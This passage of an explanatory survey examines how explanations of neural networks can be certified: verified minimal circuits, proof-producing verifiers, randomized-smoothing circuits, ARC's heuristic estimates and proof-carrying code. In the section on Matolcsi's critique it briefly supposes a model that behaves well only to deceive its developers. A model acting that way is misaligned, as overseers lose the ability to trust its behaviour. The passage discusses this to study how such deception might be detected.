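The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Shi and colleagues tested this statistically, by comparing edges with random ones. Hadad and colleagues instead define four exact versions and illustrate them with a toy network that has two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. A outputs x₂, B and C each output x₁, D and E each output x₁ XOR x₂, and F always outputs 0. The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so its output is x₂.

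| Version | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | A, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | A |

A locally minimal circuit can still contain a smaller correct circuit. For example, removing only B or only C from the circuit {A, B, C} gives wrong answers, but removing both leaves A, which is correct.

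The basic search starts with the full network and goes through the components once, from the output backwards. It removes a component whenever the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still faithful. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of queries can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search needs only logarithmically many queries, but it guarantees only quasi-minimality.

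Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also prove that faithfulness is monotonic when the circuit must satisfy both guarantees of agreement at once and two conditions hold. The first is that the patching region contains the input region. The second is that any mixture of component values from different inputs in the patching region also arises from some single input in that region. Adding a component to the circuit then only fixes that component at a value the verification already covered, so the worst case can't get worse.

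Even two neurons that always have equal values violate the second condition, because a mixture could give them different values. Hadad and colleagues chose regions that satisfy the first condition but don't report checking the second, so a checker can't assume subset-minimality in their experiments.

They also use monotonicity to look for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness, so every faithful circuit needs at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if removing P breaks the network, and so does removing Q and R together, then a faithful circuit must contain P and either Q or R, so it has at least two components. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set is a lower bound on circuit size, and if that set is itself faithful, it is a smallest circuit. On the MNIST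 network, there are 6,579 groups of up to three neurons to test for each image. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the lower bound.

### What the verifier certified

The experiments used four small image networks. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and filters (units that scan an image for a pattern) in the others. Each circuit covers three sample images and the images within ε of them. For the classifiers, all three sample images belong to one class. The table shows averages for input robustness, with removed components set to zero.

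| Network | Components | ε | Size, ordinary search | Size, verified search | Ordinary circuits that proved robust | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

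The ordinary search took less than half a second per circuit. All the circuits from the verified search are robust by construction, but the comparison shows that a few extra components are often enough to obtain the guarantee. The ordinary search tested only the three unaltered images. A fairer baseline would also have tested altered images, including ones designed to break the circuit.

The regions are tiny, whereas Gross and colleagues' proofs covered every possible input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the traffic-sign region allows a change of about a quarter of one brightness step in a standard image. Larger regions need larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε to 0.05 for MNIST, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, which is barely a simplification.

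Patching robustness showed a similar contrast. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits that an ordinary search found with zero or mean ablation proved robust, depending on the network and the ablation. These figures exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10.

A patching certificate is also weaker than its name suggests, because the replacement values come from images almost identical to x and so still contain nearly all the information about x. A certified circuit can therefore omit a component that is essential for recognising a digit if the component's value hardly changes near x. If ε were 0, the removed components would keep their original values and even an empty circuit would pass. On MNIST, the average circuit shrinks from 23.2 neurons at ε = 0.05 to 11.3 at ε = 0.005. In one run that required both guarantees, the search returned an empty circuit,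 which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results.

### Checking a verdict of "verified"

Checking a finished circuit takes less work than finding it. The single-pass search on CIFAR-10 tests whether each of 72 filters can be removed, but a checker can confirm that the final circuit is faithful by repeating one query. For local minimality, the producer could supply a counterexample for each remaining component, meaning an input on which the circuit fails without that component. The checker would then only have to run the circuit and the network on those inputs. A component that was kept because the verifier ran out of time would have no counterexample.

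Repeating the query still requires trust in the verifier, which is a complex program. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, remove some of this trust by making a verifier called Marabou record a proof that a much simpler program can check. Their example is a network that subtracts x₂ from x₁, applies ReLU, multiplies by −2 and applies ReLU again. The claim is that its output is never between 0.25 and 0.5 if x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The proof is a tree with three final cases:

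- If the first ReLU is off, x₁ − x₂ must be 0 or less, but it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first ReLU is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is outside the forbidden range.
- If both are on, the second ReLU's input must be 0 or more. But it equals −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

For the last case, the proof supplies the numbers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0. The checker multiplies the network's five linear equations by these numbers and adds the results. The sum, −2x₁ + 2x₂, exposes the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other, so the proof can always supply them and the checker never has to search for them.

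Isac and colleagues tested this on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem. However, the proof grows with the number of case splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) also states that Marabou's proof mode works with only some of the verifier's features.

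The proof checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving them correct. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN and report no proofs of this kind, so their certificates depend on the verifier being free of errors.

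*SoundnessBench* (2024) found bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Its test problems have counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search, so a verifier that reports "verified" on one of them is wrong. The bugs don't show that any of the certified circuits is wrong, but they give anyone checking a circuit a reason to want more than the verifier's verdict. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed a version of the benchmark for the 2025 competition.

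The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know which answer is right. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false "verified" can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also describe a problem with earlier rules, which allowed small numerical violations. One tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample that was valid only within the tolerance, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance for inputs. They still accept a counterexample whose output misses the required range by up to 0.0001, but no longer use it to penalise a tool that reported "verified".

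### How large a network a verifier can handle

Hadad and colleagues report that the best verifiers now handle image networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers remain a major challenge. The 2026 competition included problems on VGGNet-16, an image network with about 138 million parameters, and on a vision transformer. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on the size of the region and on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within it.

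The listed layer sizes of the networks with certified circuits imply fewer than 300,000 weights each, compared with about 124 million for GPT-2 small. Joining the circuit to the full network also makes each query harder to verify than an ordinary query on the same network.

### Voting on components after deleting examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, can certify circuits in larger networks because they don't analyse the network's arithmetic. They address a different problem: an automated search may return a different circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples that define the task. Their method, based on a technique called randomized smoothing, works with any search algorithm:

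1. Delete each example with a fixed probability p, independently of the others, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search includes each component.
3. Certify a component as "in" if its chance of inclusion is above a threshold τ, or "out" if its chance of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise abstain.
4. Build the circuit from the components certified as "in".

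For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. With 50 pictures of crocodiles, each run then keeps about 20. Suppose the search includes one component in 990 of the 1,000 runs and another in 970. Both shares exceed 95%, but the method certifies only the first. It applies a Bonferroni correction to limit the total risk of error across the network's 3,840 components to 0.1%, and under that limit the second component's true chance of being included could still be below 95%.

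The certified radius r is the number of edits to the dataset that the guarantee covers:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r is 1. If someone replaces one picture, the deletion step removes that picture in 60% of runs, and the replacement then makes no difference. The replacement can therefore change a component's chance of inclusion by at most 40 percentage points, so a component that starts above 95% stays above 55% and keeps its majority. If someone replaces two pictures, both are deleted in only 36% of runs, so the chance could fall by 64 points, to 31%.

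In their theorem, Anani and colleagues claim that a certified component stays certified after up to r edits, but this argument proves only that the search remains more likely than not to include it. Suppose the search includes a component whenever at least one of six particular pictures is present. Its chance of inclusion is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, just above the threshold for certification. If one of those pictures is removed, the chance falls to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%, so the method abstains and drops the component from the circuit. A checker can therefore rely on the component keeping its majority, but not on getting exactly the same circuit.

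Even a correct certificate of this kind shows only that a circuit is stable under changes to the dataset, not that a claim about the mechanism is true. A search that always returned the same arbitrary components would be perfectly stable. If every crocodile in the dataset is in water, deleting pictures can't reveal that a component detects water rather than crocodiles. The theorem doesn't support Anani and colleagues' claim that their circuits "provably reflect the concept", though they also warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a network's behaviour.

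Certification takes little compute because the method can reuse each picture's scores in all 1,000 runs. It took 2.4 seconds per class on the image network ResNet-101, compared with 1.0 seconds for a single ordinary search. Checking a certificate by rerunning the procedure takes as long as producing it.

### Circuits more accurate than the network

Anani and colleagues searched ResNet-101 for circuits for 100 object classes. They set everything outside a circuit to zero and measured how often the network still gave the right class. The table shows the highest accuracy over all circuit sizes and, in brackets, the share of components that the circuit kept.

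| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photos that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses and settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photos | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate, but their accuracy is poor evidence that they explain the network. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the circuits are right on 94% of the images and the network on 7%, so they disagree on at least 87%. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

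Part of the gain comes from the threshold, because certified circuits did better than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 runs. The gain also depends on how the search scores components. With two other scoring methods, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet by only one or two percentage points. On a vision transformer, the highest accuracy changed by no more than about two points.

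For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues certified edges instead of neurons. On the IOI task, the certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%. With distracting text added to the prompts, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits and 79% for the full model.

The language certificates cover up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. To reach such radii, Anani and colleagues delete each prompt with a probability of up to 0.99. At 0.99, one prompt remains on average, and about 37% of runs have none. An edge can't be included in 90% of all runs unless the search also selects it in most of the empty ones, and Anani and colleagues don't explain what the search returns when it has no prompts. If they redraw the empty samples, the deletions are no longer independent, and the radius formula doesn't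 apply without modification.

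## Estimates in place of proofs: the Alignment Research Center's programme

Compact proofs and neural network verifiers both have to rule out the worst case, which gets harder as networks grow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes using an explanation to produce a good estimate instead of a guarantee.

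A proof has to rule out any harmful structure in the leftover noise that weakened the compact proofs, and proving a lack of structure is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. But if we treat the digits as random, 1/10 is the obvious guess.

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. The reasoner assumes that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and revises the estimate if someone points out more. ARC notes that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds into another, they assume without proof that no third neuron cancels the signal.

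ARC also shared a draft heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof, which guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.953, but it approximates the errors instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

### Multiply first, correct later

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the default assumption behind such estimates. If we know the chance of A and the chance of B but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the chance of both by multiplying the two.

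Suppose we toss three coins. A means that the first and second coins land heads, and B means that the second and third do. Each has a chance of 1/4, so our first estimate of the chance that both happen is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. We then notice that A and B share the second coin. If A is true, B only needs the third coin to land heads, so the corrected estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is the exact probability.

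The same reasoning gives estimates for questions that mathematicians can't settle. A random number x up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so, treating the two as independent, x and x + 2 should both be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². This suggests there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it. Accounting for all the known correlations, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%.

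The only neighbouring primes are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. But multiplying the chances that x and x + 1 are each prime gives the same first estimate and again suggests infinitely many pairs, with a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities reflect only the uncertainty from chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a correlation.

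Turning this reasoning into a fixed procedure is harder. A heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of arguments and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker takes a statement and a proof and leaves the statement undecided if the proof fails. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have, including that its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and that irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. One of their attempts, which tracks only the correlations that an argument mentions, can return a negative estimate for the average of a squared number. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

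### Counting surprise in bits

If an explanation proves nothing, we need another way to grade it. ARC suggests surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total surprise for an explanation is the sum of two terms. The first counts the details of the explanation that could have been different, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if the explanation is right. A lower total is better.

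ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit reads all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
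| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so 256 outputs have a total surprise of 256 bits. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which lowers the surprise of each "true" output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit.

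The third row compares 15 pairs of corresponding connections and records whether their NOT gates match, which takes 15 bits. This pattern means the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of "true" from 0.75 to 0.78125. The step saves only slightly more bits than it uses. Comparing the seven pairs of AND and OR gates takes another 7 bits. The full comparison shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them must be true and no surprise remains.

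The last explanation is a proof, but the others can still get credit without proving anything. Pointing out the OR gate removes more than half of the total surprise, even though an OR gate can output "false". An explanation that listed all 256 outputs would leave no surprise, but it would itself be 256 bits long, so it would be no better than no explanation.

Researchers can also use the total surprise to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built this circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so it knows there is no further structure to find, barring a coincidence. For other systems, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

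A checker would still have to agree with the producer on how to count the bits. The OR gate takes 1 bit to specify only if AND was the only alternative and equally likely, and the alternatives are much less clear for a part of a trained network. The example also starts from all 256 outputs, whereas with a large network one could count bits this way only on a sample of inputs, and would then have to use the explanation to estimate what happens on the rest.

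### A contest with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more measurable goal. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it aims for estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation. The main motivation is rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding the catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each chance separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

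The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the structure of the network. ARC has no formal definition but gives an example. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it nearly always does. A mechanistic estimator may count those hundred outputs, but it can predict the same output on other inputs only if there is a structural reason for it.

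Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave the first detailed result for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study MLPs with n neurons in every layer and weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, as they would be before training. For each set of weights, the task is to estimate the average of every output over normally distributed inputs.

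The method calculates an approximate description of how the activations are distributed, one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. Each input coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. A neuron in the first layer adds up many weighted coordinates, so its total is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. A standard formula then gives the mean after ReLU, √2/√(2π), or about 0.56.

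Later layers are harder because their neurons receive signals that are correlated and no longer normally distributed. Tracking only the means can produce large errors. For example, if z has mean 0 and variance 1, multiplying means gives 0 × 0 = 0 for the average of z², but the true average is 1. The method therefore tracks statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution.

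A producer or checker can choose the highest cumulant order, K. At each layer, the method computes how the weights change the cumulants, then approximates the activation function with the first few terms of a series. Christiano and colleagues proposed this approach, called cumulant propagation, in 2022. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found that cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need special treatment. Without it, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

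### How much faster, and where it fails

Random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε² on a network of width n. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the best version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The theorem covers networks of a fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as the width grows. The error is an average over random networks, so the theorem doesn't bound the error for the particular network being checked.

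The experiments used ReLU networks. To measure the errors, the researchers estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers changed the last activation function to output 1 if a neuron's total is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Sampling could use 5,695 runs with similar computation, and it does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method's error was under 30% of the probability even for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

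These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that a better implementation could avoid. As the Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method often takes longer to run than sampling. The researchers also trained a small network to imitate another, using estimates instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

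Wu, Lecomte and colleagues don't know whether such methods can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is very small. Trained networks and networks chosen to defeat the method are bigger problems. Another open case is real data, such as text or photos, where the researchers have examples but no formula for the distribution.

The main limitation for checking explanations is that random networks have learned nothing. The estimator takes only the weights and needs no explanation, so the experiments can't show whether an explanation improves an estimate. In a trained network, particular high-order interactions can matter much more than in a random one. ARC expects to need "advice" that identifies these interactions and changes with each training step. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects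 the step to trained networks to be much harder.

ARC has made some progress on that step. In 2025, it was working on networks with two layers of weights in which training changes only the second. The explanation would supply coefficients describing the function the network has learned, but ARC was still looking for an efficient way to turn them into an estimate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several other problems, including random logical formulas, but these problems also involve random structure.

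### What a checker gains and loses

An estimate avoids the compounding worst-case errors that ruined many of the compact proofs, but it can be wrong without warning. In the network that finds the largest number, a checker who treated the leftover noise as random would have unknowingly underestimated its effect, whereas even the weakest proven bound was valid.

The estimate also has no error rate, unlike a confidence sequence. Its accuracy depends on whether someone has noticed the correlations that matter, and a producer may prefer not to mention some of them. Christiano and colleagues show that even a true argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose an estimator is given the sum of 100 numbers to estimate, half of them +1 and half −1, and starts by assuming that each is 0 on average. If a producer proves the values of the fifty +1s and leaves out the rest, the estimate rises from the correct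 value of 0 to 50, even though everything the producer stated is true.

Christiano and colleagues concede that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. They hope for an estimator that stays close to the right answer once it has received a good argument, whatever other arguments a dishonest party adds. A critic could then correct an estimate skewed by a producer's selective arguments by supplying a good one. But the critic would first have to find that argument, which could take as much work as explaining the network from scratch.

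ARC has considered a more blatant trick, in which the explanation contains the answer. ARC's remedy is to require the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, using an explanation that can't depend on the question. A checker could do the same by choosing questions after the producer has submitted the explanation, then comparing the estimates with samples. This would expose many false explanations of common behaviour, but it wouldn't help much with events too rare to sample, which are the ones ARC most wants to estimate.

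ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation. Suppose a training program tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A second program that monitors the training can report this, but there may be no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to accept the report without proof. ARC considered allowing extra time for verification, but this would multiply the time by the size of the network's parameters, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

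ARC plans to rely on the program that builds the explanation during training. Building it should take about as long as the training itself. Any accuracy guarantee would then hold on average over the randomness of training. This could suit a developer who wants to understand its own model, but an outside checker would have to trust the developer's record of the training or repeat the training, which is far more work than checking a certificate. Reading the explanation wouldn't help the checker, since ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand.

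The programme also requires that an explanation exist. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* states ARC's no-coincidence principle that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it, which remains a conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes wide random networks as a setting for studying a computational version of the principle.

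### Facts that have no explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left very sceptical that the programme could succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he objects that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is the man's name, and an explanation of the prediction has to include this as an unexplained fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked" as an unexplained fact, it could fail to reveal that the model behaves well only to deceive its developers. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

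An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. It would accept unexplained facts only about data from outside the system, and it prefers those facts to be simple. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that realistic uses can't avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

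The 2026 reply also gives an example of success. Researchers would use the workings of a chess-playing network to predict how much losing its queen lowers its chance of beating a given opponent, and their prediction would be more accurate than an estimate from playing a set of games. ARC can't yet do this, but outsiders could test such a prediction by having the network and its opponent play many more games.

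## What checking costs and what the checker must still trust

Computer scientists had to deal with untrusted producers long before anyone tried to certify explanations of neural networks. In the 1990s, an application that needed only some of the packets arriving at a computer could give the operating system a small filter program to select them. The filter ran fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or hostile filter could do serious damage there.

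### Programs that come with a proof

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the supplier attach a proof that the filter obeys the kernel's safety rules. Checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. A common alternative, which interpreted each filter step by step and checked its memory accesses, was about ten times slower. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the general method:

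1. The user publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and what must be true when it starts and ends.
2. A fixed procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
4. The user computes the formula again and runs a checker to confirm that the proof establishes it.

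The last step stops a supplier from sending a valid proof about some other program. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if it doesn't, the altered program is still safe. The user has to trust only the policy and the checker, and a basic checker takes a couple of pages of code.

The closest thing to a mechanistic explanation here is a loop invariant, a statement that is true on every pass through a loop. One of Necula's examples adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one memory register still points to a valid list and another still holds a whole number. Finding invariants can be hard, but the user doesn't have to trust them, because a wrong one can't lead to a valid proof of a false claim. The same is true of the table of gaps in the compact proofs and the neuron labels in the group-operation networks.

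For a neural network, the program is the set of weights. The policy is the behaviour, the inputs and the required score, for example finding the largest number on at least 95% of four-number lists. The proof is the record of the computation that produces a bound on the score, together with the argument that the bound is valid.

Interpretability certificates differ from proof-carrying code in two important ways. "Reads only permitted memory" has an exact definition that applies to any program, but qualities people want from a language model, such as honesty, have no comparable definition. Also, the user writes the policy in proof-carrying code, whereas the people who build an interpretability certificate usually also choose the behaviour, the inputs and the ablation.

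### Who does the work

In the table below, the second and third columns list the producer's work, and the fourth lists the checker's. Every method requires the checker to trust the definition of the behaviour and the choice of inputs, so the last column lists only what else the checker must trust.

| Method | Finding the explanation | Building the certificate | Checking it | What a pass guarantees | What else to trust |
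|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | By hand | Draw the graphs, run the swaps | Rerun the swaps | A score on the swaps tried, with no error rate | The graphs, the code |
| Hypothesis tests | By hand or automated search | Run the tests | Rerun the tests | For an ideal circuit, only that no fault showed up | The ablation method, the sample size |
| Confidence sequences | By any means | Run until the bound is good enough | Repeat with new random draws | An average score above a bound, with a stated risk of error | The intervention distribution, honest sampling |
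| Compact proofs of accuracy | By hand | Write a program and an argument | Read the argument once, run the program | Accuracy above a bound over all inputs | The argument, the code, rounding |
| Bound on an MLP layer | By hand | Derive an error formula | Apply it to the weights | A limit on the error of part of one layer | The argument, the code, rounding |
| Verifier for group operations | By hand at first, then automated | Write the verifier once, label each network's neurons | Run the verifier | Accuracy above a bound over all inputs | The argument, the code, rounding |
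| General neural network verifiers | Automated search | Part of the search | Repeat one query | Agreement within a tolerance throughout a small region | The verifier, rounding, the replacement values |
| Randomized smoothing | Automated search | Repeat the search 1,000 times | Repeat it all again | Components keep their majority after a few edits to the data | Independent deletions, the code |
| ARC's estimates | A program run during training (planned) | Part of the training | Run the estimator | Nothing for an individual network | That the explanation omits nothing important |

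Rounding matters most in the rows with claims of certainty. A statistical test allows for errors far larger than any likely rounding error, but a proof has no such margin unless someone builds one in.

### Two kinds of saving

Checking a certificate can take less work than running the network on every input, or less work than finding the explanation. A method can achieve the first saving without the second.

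The evidence for the first saving is good, but only for toy networks. The cubic proof for the network that finds the largest of four numbers takes tens of thousands of times fewer operations than brute force, even on a cautious estimate. On a laptop, the verifier for group operations was about three times as fast as brute force.

The second saving has had less testing. The gap table is a clear example of it, since a simple search for the best gaps takes longer than brute force, while checking them takes about two million operations. The circuits of Hadad and colleagues are another, because confirming that a finished circuit is faithful takes only one query. With the statistical methods, checking a score takes about as much computation as producing it, so the checker saves only the work of finding the explanation.

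These comparisons count computation but not people's time. Researchers had to work out how the networks function, devise the proofs and write the arguments, and a checker has to read those arguments. One argument can cover many networks, which reduces the work per network, but a user of proof-carrying code never has to read a proof. To get the same benefit, researchers would have to write the argument in a language that a computer can check. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a study of when a system can do without some of its inputs, is a partial example. It links some of its results to statements in Lean, a language for such proofs, but leaves its proofs about computational difficulty in ordinary mathematical prose.

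Necula wrote that checking a proof "is believed to be much easier" than finding one. For circuits, whether this is true depends on the question.

### Which questions about circuits are hard

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can confirm quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Whether a circuit agrees with the network on every input is a coNP question, because a single input on which they disagree proves that the answer is "no". If they always agree, there may be no short proof of it.

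Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many questions of this kind for MLPs. They distinguished local faithfulness (on one input) from global faithfulness (on every input). In the table, "hard" means no known method is fast for every network.

| What one wants | Finding it | Checking a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
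| A circuit below a given size, faithful on one input | Hard | Easy: run the circuit and the network once |
| A circuit below a given size, faithful on every input | Harder still | Easy to refute with one input, hard to confirm |
| A quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Easy | Easy: remove the critical component and run again |
| The smallest circuit for one input | Hard | Hard: rule out every smaller circuit |

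Many of these questions stay hard even if the network has limited depth or an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular trained network is hard to analyse.

A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one critical component, which a binary search can find quickly. Suppose the full network has 1,000 components, and we add them one at a time to an empty circuit. The empty circuit is unfaithful and the full one is faithful, so some addition must turn an unfaithful circuit into a faithful one. Halving the range at each step finds such an addition in about 10 tests. But if the critical component comes late in the order, the circuit will contain nearly the whole network.

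Stronger kinds of minimality are hard to check because they involve circuits nobody has proposed. A checker may have to rule out about a billion subsets to confirm that a 30-component circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit. Removing components one at a time isn't enough, because the effects of some components may cancel each other out.

Simas shows that inputs are easier in this respect. If a system has to handle every combination of input values, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs that preserves its decisions. For each input in the set, there are two cases that differ only in that input and need different decisions. These pairs are a short certificate that every input in the set is necessary. It is harder to show that the inputs outside the set are unnecessary. For a system described by a compact logic circuit, checking this for even a single input is coNP-complete (as hard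 as any question in coNP), even if there are only two possible decisions.

Simas also gives an example where knowing a system's structure makes the check manageable. A classifier recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion combinations of values. The classifier is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups that share a prediction, so the check could compare groups instead of billions of individual inputs. But this requires knowing the structure first, and a neural network doesn't provide it.

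### Why not just take a random sample?

About 18,500 random lists, out of 16.8 million possible ones, are enough to estimate the four-number network's accuracy to within one percentage point. Sampling also requires no explanation of the network, so it is a serious objection to building certificates at all.

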